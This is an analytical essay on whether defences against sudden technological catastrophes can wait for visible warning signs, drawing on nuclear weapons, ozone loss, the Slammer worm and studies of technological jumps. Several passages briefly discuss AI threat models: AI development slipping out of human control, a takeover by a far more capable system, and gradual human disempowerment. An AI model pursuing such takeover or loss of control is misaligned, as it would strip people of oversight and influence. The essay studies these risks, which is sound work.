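# Sudden technological dangers and whether preparation can wait until they are visible

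## What does it mean to say that a danger arrives too suddenly to prepare for?

Some people who study large-scale disasters argue that the worst dangers from technology, unlike familiar ones, could grow from a remote possibility into an emergency very quickly and with few reliable warning signs. They think that by the time most people could see such a danger, it would be too late to build a defence, so governments, companies and researchers have to prepare while the danger is still uncertain and accept that some of the preparation will turn out to be useless. Versions of the argument exist for nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and, most often in recent years, artificial intelligence (AI).

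The dangers at issue are mostly possible global catastrophes. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008) uses that term loosely for events that do serious damage to human well-being worldwide. An earthquake that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion does not qualify. A flu pandemic that kills 10 million or costs $10 trillion does, even if some region escapes, and the book leaves the boundary between those points vague. Nick Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2002) singled out the worst class, existential catastrophes, which end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The US Congress, in 2022 provisions now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, counted only human extinction as existential, and Greaves surveys a range of competing definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. The permanence of the loss is what matters for timing.

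### Warning time and response time

Whether preparation can safely wait depends on two lengths of time. Warning time is the time between the first sign of danger that most informed people accept and the point after which nobody can prevent serious harm. Response time is the time people need to build and deploy an adequate defence once they decide to start. Waiting for the sign is safe only if warning time exceeds response time. Even then, people have to start promptly, because every month they deliberate after the sign leaves them one month less to respond.

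Suppose a danger gives two years of warning, counted from the first accepted sign to the last chance to prevent the harm, and the defence takes five years to build. People who start building at the first sign will finish three years too late. To finish just in time, they would have to start three years before the sign. The head start must be at least as long as the response time minus the warning time, here 5 − 2 = 3 years. A sensible planner would want more, since with only three years a six-month delay anywhere in the work would make the defence too late. For at least three years before the sign, somebody has to pay for a defence against something that most informed people do not yet believe in.

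Comets are a useful illustration because we can work out in advance how long we have before one arrives, which is true of few technological dangers. SMPAG, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, in which space agencies plan responses to asteroids and comets, counts the available time from when it is confirmed that an object is on course to hit Earth, and treats one to a few years as short warning. Confirmation can come well after discovery. Comet Siding Spring passed close to Mars in October 2014, about 22 months after its discovery, and astronomers spent roughly six of those months working out that it would miss, the NASA chemist Joseph Nuth told Jon Kelvey of the magazine *Aerospace America*. If a comet like it had been heading for Earth, 16 months would have remained. Nuth estimates that building and testing a spacecraft takes 36 to 48 months, so a spacecraft started only after confirmation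 would be at least 20 months late, not counting its flight time.

Nuth proposes shortening the response time by building two spacecraft in advance and keeping them in storage, one to study the comet and one to carry a nuclear device. Paul Chodas, who directs the Center for Near Earth Object Studies at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, would rather spend the money on spotting comets earlier, which lengthens the warning, though he told Kelvey that the next generation of telescopes will not help much with comets of this type. The definition of response time also requires an "adequate" response, and a successful demonstration can fall far short of one. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft struck a small asteroid and changed its orbit, but when Nuth simulated deflecting Bennu, an asteroid half a kilometre across, it took 87 impactors, each about six times as massive as DART.

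### The four premises

Spelled out, the argument for preparing early rests on four claims:

1. Escalation is fast. Little time passes between the danger's first appearance and the point after which nobody can prevent serious harm.
2. Reliable signs are lacking. Nothing that people can observe beforehand would convince most informed people early enough.
3. Preparation is slow. An adequate defence takes years, and extra money or staff cannot shorten the work very much.
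4. The harm is permanent. Nobody can repair it afterwards and do better next time.

Fast escalation and a lack of early signs leave little warning time, while preparation takes a long time. Because the harm would be permanent, preparing too late would be much worse than a setback people could learn from.

*Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that there is a decent chance AI development will slip out of human control once AI systems can do all AI research themselves. It adds that this could happen quietly inside a laboratory, and that nobody knows where the threshold lies. It draws an analogy with primate brains. A chimpanzee's brain is built much like a human one but is about a quarter of the size, and an observer comparing primate brains would have had trouble saying which species would one day walk on the moon. The analogy supports the idea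 that smooth growth in an underlying quantity can produce a large change in ability. It gives less support to the idea that no signs would come first, since the observer could also have watched how the animals behaved.

The case for early preparation is weaker if any one of the four claims is false. A storm can form within days, but people can still prepare if the forecast comes early enough and boarding up the windows takes an afternoon. Escalation is fast in that case, but the defence is quick and there is a leading indicator, a measurable quantity that changes reliably before an event and early enough to act on. If escalation is slow, people may have years to prepare even after a late first sign. If they can repair the harm, they suffer from responding late but also learn what to build for the next occasion. The world recovered from the influenza pandemic of 1918, which was a global catastrophe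 by any of the definitions above.

Most of these claims are matters of degree, so the case weakens gradually. Ten years of warning is plenty for a danger that takes two years to prepare for, but far too little for one that takes fifteen. The four claims are also less probable together than any one of them is alone. Somebody who gives each a probability of 80%, and treats them as independent, should give all four together about 41%. The probability could be higher, because the claims are probably not independent: a danger that escalates fast also leaves less time for signs to appear. Even a probability well under 41% might justify a good deal of preparation if the catastrophe were bad enough.

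The careers organisation 80,000 Hours argues in *Even if we can't lower catastrophic risks now, we should do something* that some preparation takes decades. It imagines a memo arriving in 2050 with the news that someone will invent smarter-than-human AI within five years. By then, it says, it would be too late to develop trained experts, people with enough credibility and contacts to change policy quickly, controls on weapons proliferation, or better forecasting inside governments. The decades-long timescale is plausible for careers and institutions, but these examples are mostly general capacities, with hardly any specific defences. They therefore support training people early more than building any particular device early. 80,000 Hours also grants that work on a technology that does not yet exist is better informed the later it happens.

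The philosopher Toby Ord, in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, gives a more general reason why extra money cannot always speed up work. Some tasks have what he calls serial depth, meaning that their steps must be done one after another no matter how many people help, just as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Deep research may be like this. However, Ord says serial depth is the factor he is least certain of, and the examples he knew from business took a couple of years at most. Whether a response would take decades therefore has to be established separately for each danger.

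### Four meanings of "sudden"

Writers on this subject use "sudden" for at least four different things, and evidence for one often passes as evidence for another.

- A jump in what a technology can do: the atomic bomb let a single aircraft destroy a city.
- Rapid spread: a computer worm copies itself across the internet before administrators can patch their machines.
- Late public awareness: a drought deepens for months before a government treats it as an emergency.
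- Rapid harm: an explosion at a chemical plant kills the people nearby within seconds.

A sudden jump in capability mainly makes forecasting harder, because it leaves no trend to extend. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, the US military chief of staff at the end of the Second World War, who said of the atomic bomb, "The bomb will never go off." Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, but the bomb depended on physics that almost nobody had suspected a few decades earlier. A jump in capability does not necessarily spread the new power widely, however. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, cost more than $20 billion in today's money, and that expense kept the number of nuclear powers very small for some years. If there had been a cheap way to make a bomb, nuclear weapons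 might have spread rapidly after the jump.

Spread shortens the time between the first case and the point where containment fails, especially when it goes unnoticed. Bostrom's 2002 list of dangers included an engineered virus with high mortality and a long delay between infection and illness. People would carry such a virus across the world before the first patients alarmed anybody, leaving almost no time to contain it after the first warning.

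When people become aware of a danger late, it can feel sudden even if it develops slowly. *Overcoming barriers to proactive response in slow-onset disasters* describes hazards that should in theory be easy to deal with because they build gradually, but that people often ignore until they become critical emergencies. These dangers need a different remedy, because faster construction helps little if the signs were there all along and nobody accepted them. By the definition above, the warning time starts only when most informed people accept the signs.

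"Sudden" can mean that the harm happens quickly, and this is the meaning that most easily misleads. Ord (2020) describes in *The Precipice* how the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59, cut off from radio contact and under depth charges from American warships, ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo on 27 October 1962. The political officer agreed. Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be aboard and refused, and the submarine surfaced. A launch would probably have led to full-scale nuclear war with almost no notice to anyone on land, but people had known for more than a decade that such a war was possible. Building a defence that takes years, such as an arms-control treaty or a safer chain of command, requires knowing that the danger exists but not when it will strike.

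Official classifications do not settle what counts as sudden either, because a danger is too sudden only in relation to a particular defence. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, in *The Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction* (2017), classes epidemic disease as a slow-onset disaster, along with drought and sea-level rise, and keeps "sudden-onset" for events like earthquakes and chemical explosions. An epidemic is slow compared with an explosion, but it can be very fast compared with the time it takes to develop and manufacture a new vaccine.

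### Why trial and error fails for existential risks

The permanence of the harm is the part of the argument with the longest history in philosophy, and Bostrom gave the best-known version of it. He describes trial and error as seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from the experience. People learned to deal with car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters like Chernobyl this way, because such things happened repeatedly and there were always survivors to learn from them. An existential catastrophe would leave no survivors, or none able to put things right. Bostrom therefore calls the reactive approach "unworkable" for this class of risk, and asks for foresight and a willingness to accept the burdens of prevention before any such disaster has happened. Ord made a similar point to Axios, in *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), as Covid-19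 was spreading: "Humanity mostly learns through trial and error." He did not regard Covid-19 as a plausible existential threat, so in that case people could at least learn from their mistakes.

Bostrom's reasoning is hard to fault, but people sometimes take too much from it. It rules out waiting for the catastrophe itself, but not waiting for a sign that one is coming. If scientists could see an existential danger fifty years ahead, there would still be no second attempt, but most of the work could safely begin when the sign appeared. To show that preparation must start earlier, one must also show that the warning would be short and that the response would take a long time. Smaller events can also be informative. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that small meteor impacts help people estimate the chance of a large one, though he saw no precedent of any kind for most of the serious existential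 risks.

The opposing view is that people should use a new technology, watch it and fix its harms as they appear. This is how people ordinarily handle new technology, and it has usually worked. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky credited trial and error with most improvements in medicine, public health and product design, according to a summary of his work by Contemporary Thinkers.

Wildavsky did not think this held everywhere. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) accepted that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and end in catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Bostrom, on the other side of the debate, took a similar position 24 years later. People still disagree about which technologies carry this risk and how much warning there would be.

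Having no second attempt does not settle how long people should hold a technology back. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building AI far more capable than humans to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Counting only the interests of people who already exist, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, because those people will die anyway if nothing changes.

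## Have past technological dangers arrived suddenly or built up slowly?

Nuclear weapons, the thinning of the ozone layer, and Slammer, a computer worm that spread across the internet in 2003, are three technological dangers with histories detailed enough to test the argument. For each, we know roughly when somebody first warned of it on theoretical grounds, when most informed people accepted a sign that it was real, when it first did serious harm, and how people responded. The harm came more than six years after the accepted sign for nuclear weapons, but only minutes after it for Slammer. Ozone loss was already severe when scientists first reported it.

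### Nuclear weapons

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist in Britain, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power was talking moonshine. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read a report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of a way to get that power. If a neutron that struck a nucleus knocked loose two more, those two could release four, and so on. About eighty doublings produce enough neutrons to split roughly every atom in a kilogram of uranium, and in a bomb they take less than a millionth of a second.

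The historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. He expected that many people would think action "premature" until it was too late. The leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they had good grounds, because the mechanisms he then had in mind would not have worked. He was still searching through the elements for a suitable one and had not yet reached uranium.

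Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus in Berlin in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch then explained what had happened. Szilard, by then in New York, went to Enrico Fermi at Columbia University and asked for secrecy. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both had wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

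By mid-March 1939 the Columbia physicists had found that each fission releases about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look just possible. Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to ask the *Physical Review* to hold the papers back. Within weeks, prominent British physicists, a rival group in Washington, the journal's editor and, reluctantly, Niels Bohr supported them. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his team feared losing credit and research money. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. In addition, a mistaken press release had persuaded them that the main facts were already public in America.

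On 22 April 1939 the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in both countries. It is the best candidate for the first accepted sign, because it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. It did not show that a usable bomb was possible. Most physicists still pictured a device containing tons of natural uranium, until Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out in Britain in the spring of 1940 that a small mass of the rare isotope uranium-235 would be enough.

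The secrecy campaign did better in its second year. Fermi and a student had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing them in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, sided with Szilard, and Fermi withheld it. German scientists measured carbon later in 1940, got the wrong answer, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper that in effect explained how to make plutonium, the explosive in the Nagasaki bomb. By the summer of 1940, the physicist Gregory Breit, who had discussed the problem at length with Szilard and Eugene Wigner, was vetting American fission papers through a committee that had no government involvement.

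Weart thinks publication of the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *New report* (2015) summarises a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with risks from AI. It concludes more cautiously that Szilard probably slowed the German project, but that this may have mattered little because Germany was far behind the United States for unrelated reasons. The cautious view seems safer, since German officials decided in 1942 against a full-scale attempt at a bomb. Still, Szilard's early start had some practical use. The scheme his group cabled to Paris in 1939 was close to the one he had drafted in 1935, and the censorship that finally worked grew partly out of his persistence, though it also depended on the war. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that six months earlier he would have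 opposed any such procedure.

Fermi's team ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction in a pile of graphite and uranium in Chicago on 2 December 1942, and an American bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The bombing came almost twelve years after Szilard's idea, a little over six after the French paper and less than three after the pile. A few hundred physicists therefore saw the danger build up over several years, but the public and most governments had no warning because the programme was secret. The secrecy that Szilard wanted in order to slow Hitler also hid the danger from people who might have prepared for nuclear weapons. The main treaty against their spread, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature only in 1968.

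### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use around 1930 as a safe replacement for toxic and flammable refrigerants. In 1973 James Lovelock and colleagues reported that nearly all the CFCs ever made of the two main kinds were still in the air, and said they posed "no conceivable hazard". A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that ultraviolet light would break up the molecules in the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life on the ground from that light.

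Some governments acted on the theory and its supporting studies years before anyone observed the damage. According to *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*, the United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978. The public lost interest after a 1982 summary by the US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss of ozone at 5 to 7% if production of the two main CFCs continued at its 1977 level. Manufacturers kept selling CFCs for refrigerators, foam and cleaning.

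In 1985 Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that more than half the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Looking back in a newspaper article, Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Molina and Rowland, wrote that the ozone hole "came as a total surprise" (*Emission to kill*, 2001). Chemists had expected most of the loss to occur much higher in the atmosphere, and nobody had thought it would be worst in the part of the world farthest from the factories.

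The ozone hole was hard to foresee because it needed five things to happen together, which Crutzen (2004) lists in order in *The Ozone Hole*. The air has to be colder than about −80 °C for particles of ice and nitric acid to form. Two harmless chlorine compounds react on the surfaces of these particles to produce chlorine gas. Sunlight returns after the polar night and splits the gas into single atoms. The atoms destroy ozone in a catalytic cycle that regenerates the chlorine. Finally, a stable vortex of wind over the pole brings down more reactive chlorine from above.

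The same chemistry explains why a slow build-up produced an abrupt change. In the key step of the cycle, two molecules of chlorine monoxide react with each other, so the rate of ozone loss depends on the square of their concentration. When the concentration grew by 4% a year, doubling every eighteen years, the loss grew by about 8% a year and doubled every nine. By the time the stratosphere held six times its natural amount of chlorine, the loss was 36 times as great. Crutzen and Lelieveld (2001) describe a further feedback in which the stratosphere cools because there is less ozone to absorb sunlight, and more of the damaging particles form in the colder air.

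The Nobel Prize's *Press release* for the 1995 award notes that negotiations over CFCs had lacked real urgency before Farman discovered the ozone hole. Two years after the discovery, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, and by 1996 developed countries had largely stopped making CFCs. That is fast for a treaty, but the gases stay in the atmosphere for 50 to 100 years, so the hole will keep returning until at least the middle of this century.

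*The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* (Guan, Santer and colleagues, 2026) used 16 runs of a climate and chemistry model to estimate when ozone damage would have stood out from natural variation if modern satellites had been measuring ozone since 1950. In the upper stratosphere over the tropics, it would have stood out in 1957, mainly because of carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent that was widely used before CFCs were. Over Antarctica, it would have stood out in 1976, nine years before Farman's paper. However, a small dip in 1957 would probably have alarmed nobody, since the theory that explained it came 17 years later.

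What scientists knew about ozone in 1985 owed a good deal to luck. Farman's colleagues had been measuring Antarctic ozone carefully since the 1950s, and earlier worries about supersonic aircraft had already led chemists to study the stratosphere. Crutzen took up the subject in the 1960s because he wanted to do pure science, and he writes in *The Background of an Ozone Researcher* that he did so "without the slightest anticipation of what lay ahead".

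Atom for atom, bromine is almost a hundred times as dangerous to ozone as chlorine. In his Nobel lecture, Crutzen argued that if the chemical industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. Nobody can check whether industry would have made bromine compounds in such quantities. But the chemistry is sound, and industry did not choose chlorine to protect the ozone layer, because nobody considered either element's effect on it before 1974. An abstract of one of Crutzen's lectures, filed under *Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1995*, calls mankind "very lucky".

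### The Slammer worm

The Slammer worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. It began infecting computers shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, doubled every 8.5 seconds, and reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). At that doubling rate, a worm spreads from one machine to 75,000 in about sixteen doublings, or a little over two minutes. Growth slowed after about three minutes because the infected machines were sending more than 55 million probes a second and parts of the network had no bandwidth left. Code Red, a 2001 worm, doubled every 37 minutes and would have needed about ten hours for the same sixteen doublings.

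Nobody could organise a defence in that time, and Moore, Paxson and colleagues write in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that human response was ineffective. The worm carried no destructive code, but its traffic alone stopped cash machines from working and caused airlines to cancel flights. Network operators began filtering it out within hours.

Three of the researchers who later analysed Slammer had presented a paper at a 2002 conference showing that a well-designed worm might take over the internet in as little as fifteen minutes. Bradner (2003) remembers that the paper met with some scepticism. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw in July 2002, six months before the attack, but many administrators had not installed it. Slammer is the clearest example here of a danger with almost no warning time, but a cheap defence already existed, and administrators could use it without knowing when an attack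 would come. People remember Slammer as a nuisance because the harm was reversible.

| Danger | First theoretical warning | First accepted sign | First serious harm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1933–35: Szilard's chain reaction and his proposal for secrecy | April 1939: French estimate of neutrons per fission | 6 August 1945: Hiroshima | 1940: American physicists censor fission research; 1968: Non-Proliferation Treaty |
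| Ozone depletion | 1974: Molina and Rowland's theory | 1985: report of the Antarctic hole | By 1985: more than half of Antarctic ozone lost each spring, over a region with very few people | 1978: US ban on CFC aerosols; 1987: Montreal Protocol; 1996: most production ends in developed countries |
| Slammer worm | 2002: paper on very fast worms | 25 January 2003, about 05:30 UTC: the worm itself | Within minutes | July 2002: patch; January 2003: filtering within hours |

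In all three cases, someone gave a theoretical warning before the accepted sign appeared. The warning came about eleven years earlier for ozone, more than five for nuclear weapons and less than one for Slammer. Part of the defence was also in place before the sign for ozone and Slammer, so early action was possible, but it covered only spray cans for ozone and protected only systems run by the more diligent administrators for Slammer.

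### Harms that built up over decades

Other technologies did enormous damage gradually. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Britain introduced dust controls in the 1930s and completed its ban on asbestos in 1999. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by inhaling the fibres, usually takes decades to appear, and the deaths run into the hundreds of thousands.

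Leaded petrol took a similar course. Several workers died making the lead additive in 1924. At a government conference the next year, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that the public would be poisoned so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before anybody noticed the danger. He was right. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

The fullest collection of such histories is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second of two volumes. Each case study had to cover when the first plausible warning came, what society did with it, and what the costs and benefits of acting would have been. Most of the cases were what the agency calls false negatives, in which early warnings existed but nobody took preventive action. Ozone depletion, one of the supposedly sudden dangers, is a case in the first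 volume, published in 2001.

This is strong evidence that people can ignore a good warning for a very long time, but much weaker evidence that early warnings are usually right, because the editors mostly picked substances already known to be harmful and then looked back for the first person to say so. The editors knew about this problem. For the first volume, they asked the authors to judge decisions by what people knew at the time, and they looked for false positives, meaning precautions that later proved unnecessary. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that they found none strong enough to include, though they listed the millennium computer bug as one to examine later.

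The second volume made up for this with a chapter in which Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and found that only four were real false alarms, including the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976. Critics had been calling too many things false alarms. But the count leaves out wrong warnings that everybody ignored, because nobody has a reason to write their history. Without them, there is no way to know what share of early warnings deserves a response.

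### Could the worst dangers accumulate?

The harms from asbestos and lead built up slowly, and neither came close to ending civilisation. Some researchers think an existential catastrophe could also build up slowly. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas criticise research on existential risk for concentrating on hazards that could destroy humanity by themselves, such as an asteroid or an engineered plague. They divide risk into the hazard, the vulnerability of the society it strikes, and that society's exposure to it. If vulnerability and exposure are high enough, an unremarkable hazard may be enough to cause such a catastrophe. People could therefore do useful work on fragile food supplies, for example, without knowing what will disrupt them, which makes the lack of specific warning signs less of an obstacle to preparation.

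Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies a related idea to AI in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). The type she calls decisive is an abrupt event, typically a takeover by a system far more capable than humans. In the accumulative type, smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption interact over years and weaken a society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

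A made-up example shows how a slow decline can end in a sudden disaster. Suppose a society can absorb a shock of size 100, its resilience falls by 5% a year, and it faces occasional shocks of size 50. It survives every shock for the first thirteen years. In the fourteenth year its resilience drops below 50, and the next shock is fatal, though no bigger than the earlier ones. People who judged the danger by counting past disasters would have seen nothing wrong, although measuring resilience directly would have given them more than a decade of warning if there was an agreed way to measure it.

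*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over society without any triggering event. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight wars and make culture. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions face less pressure to look after people. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies has less need to keep taxpayers content, as is already true of some oil states. Losing influence in one area also weakens it in others, because companies that no longer rely on workers can spend their money on changing the law. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it, and the process doesn't require any AI system to seize power or want to.

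The mechanism is plausible, and the oil states are evidence for one part of it. But people would still have votes, property and their own capable AI advisers during the process, and they might notice and object. Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition would put any company or country that held back at a disadvantage. That reply is stronger for companies than for electorates, which have restricted profitable technologies such as CFCs before. No whole society has ever lost its influence in this way, so the argument relies more on analogy than the case for fast dangers does.

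The first premise of the argument for early preparation is that dangers escalate quickly. If the accumulative view is correct, this is false for some of the worst dangers. The conclusion could still be true, because a slow process may pass the point of no return before most people agree that anything is wrong.

### How people can recognise a slow danger too late

The simplest reason is the delay between cause and effect. Suppose a dust causes a fatal disease thirty years after exposure. By the time the first cases appear, thirty years' worth of workers have already breathed it in, and even an immediate ban can't help them. They had no warning before they were exposed, even though the danger took three decades to develop. CFCs caused a similar problem, because their chlorine kept damaging the ozone layer long after factories stopped making them.

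A slow change also alters what people regard as normal. By the middle of the twentieth century, practically everyone in an industrial country had lead in their blood, so doctors took typical levels to be natural. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that the typical American carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. Researchers got better evidence about petrol's role only when people began to use less of it. Between 1976 and 1980, average blood lead in the United States fell by more than a third, closely following the decline in sales of leaded petrol.

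Meanwhile, the defence gets harder to build. Dropping leaded petrol in 1925 would have meant choosing another additive for a fairly new product. Fifty years later, it meant changing refineries, filling stations and a large share of the world's cars, against the opposition of companies that made money from the additive. The time needed to respond can therefore lengthen while evidence accumulates, and a society that waits for certainty may then face a longer delay before it is protected.

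### How much a few cases can prove

Slammer shows that there is not always time to organise a defence after the first accepted sign, and asbestos shows that serious technological harm does not always come on fast. The cases above cannot show how common either pattern is, because they are far from a fair sample. Writers choose them for being dramatic, well documented and already familiar from earlier arguments.

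Even a fair sample of three would be weak evidence of how often technological dangers are sudden. If 37% of all such dangers were sudden, three drawn at random would all be sudden about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). So three sudden cases out of three would not rule out, at the usual statistical standard, that nearly two-thirds of dangers are slow. The dating is also open to dispute. The atomic bomb came twelve years after Szilard's idea but less than three years after the Chicago pile, and either starting point has support from physicists of the time.

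No technology has yet caused an existential catastrophe, so every case on record comes from milder dangers. The worst dangers might develop faster, more slowly or simply differently, and better sampling of past cases cannot settle which. Researchers have better evidence on the narrower question of how often technologies leap ahead of their previous trend, because they have searched systematically for such jumps and measured their size.

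## How fast can a technology go from harmless to dangerous?

A technology can catch people unprepared by leaping far ahead of its previous trend. It can also follow its trend exactly and still reach a dangerous level within months, if the trend is steep enough. Historical evidence suggests that big leaps are uncommon. Steep trends are the more pressing problem for AI, because one widely used measure of AI capability is now growing about tenfold a year.

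### How often technologies leap ahead of their trend

The largest search for sudden leaps in technology is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts. The group listed inventions that its researchers or other people suspected of causing sudden progress, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. For each invention, it chose a quantity that the invention might have improved and gathered historical data on that quantity. The result was 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, book production and the strength of chess programs.

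A discontinuity is a single step of progress far above the previous trend, and its size can be measured in years. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and was growing by 2 units a year, and a new machine now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the size of the discontinuity is 95 years.

Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress, and 15 had one equal to more than a century. However, many of the old trends were too patchy to extrapolate confidently. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), from AI Impacts, describes the ten events that produced a jump of more than a century and were also clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

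| Event | Quantity | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
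| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

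Most of these ten jumps threatened nobody. Only three were weapons, and the Paris Gun was a poor weapon, so there were far fewer sudden dangers than jumps.

The AI Impacts study also doesn't show how often technologies in general jump. The researchers chose trends where they expected to find jumps, which likely makes jumps look more common than they are. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound. The true rate could still be higher, because the data for some trends covered only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it.

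The measured size of a jump also depends on which trend and which metric researchers choose. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years early if they were already on an accelerating curve. The accelerating curve fits the warships of the period better. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in energy per kilogram, but not clearly a jump in explosive power per dollar.

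The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by starting from 50 technologies on a list that Wikipedia editors had compiled for other reasons. Sempere judged that 19 of them had a discontinuity and another 13 might have, and that 12 of the 50 (24%) had a big one. Sempere guessed that about a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave 4 of the 50, or 8%. In the AI Impacts sample, 12 of the 38 trends (32%) contained a jump that was both large and robust.

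Sempere's sample is fairer, but the measurement is cruder because it mostly consisted of reading the Wikipedia article on each technology and making a judgement. Sempere also admits that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them. Together, the two studies suggest that a minority of technologies make big jumps, though not a negligible one. Among technologies that jumped at all, Sempere put the chance of a jump at roughly 1% a year, or almost 10% over a decade.

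### Steep trends without a jump

Suppose a capability doubles every 3.6 months and becomes dangerous at eight times its present level. It would reach that level after three doublings, or 10.8 months. This would be a discontinuity of zero years by AI Impacts' method, because the capability stayed on its trend. But a regulator who reviewed the technology once a year would find it at an eighth of the dangerous level at one review and about 25% above the dangerous level at the next.

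The same arithmetic shows how early people must start to prepare. If a defence takes R months to build and the capability doubles every D months, work has to begin when the capability is at 2^(−R/D) of the dangerous level. For a defence that takes two years:

| Doubling time | Time to grow eightfold | Level at which work must start |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10.8 months | 1% of the dangerous level |
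| 7 months | 21 months | 9% |
| 24 months | 6 years | 50% |

Few people would accept a capability at 1% of the dangerous level as a sign of danger, so steep growth shortens the warning time even when everybody can see the trend. It also limits how much time people gain if the dangerous level is higher than they thought. If the capability grows tenfold a year, a level twice as high gives them only 3.6 more months.

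A threshold can turn steady progress into an abrupt effect. Grace's best example is the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, which the fastest ocean liners averaged by 1909. With enough range to cross the ocean, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. But aeroplanes could not cross until they could fly some 1,600 miles, and they kept getting faster in the meantime. When they reached that range in 1919, sixteen years of improvement in their speed showed up all at once in the record for Atlantic crossings.

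Intercontinental missiles had a similar history. An unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first missile with enough range was bound to be far faster than any aircraft. Grace points out that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted this jump. People can anticipate crossing a threshold if they know where it is and can measure progress toward it.

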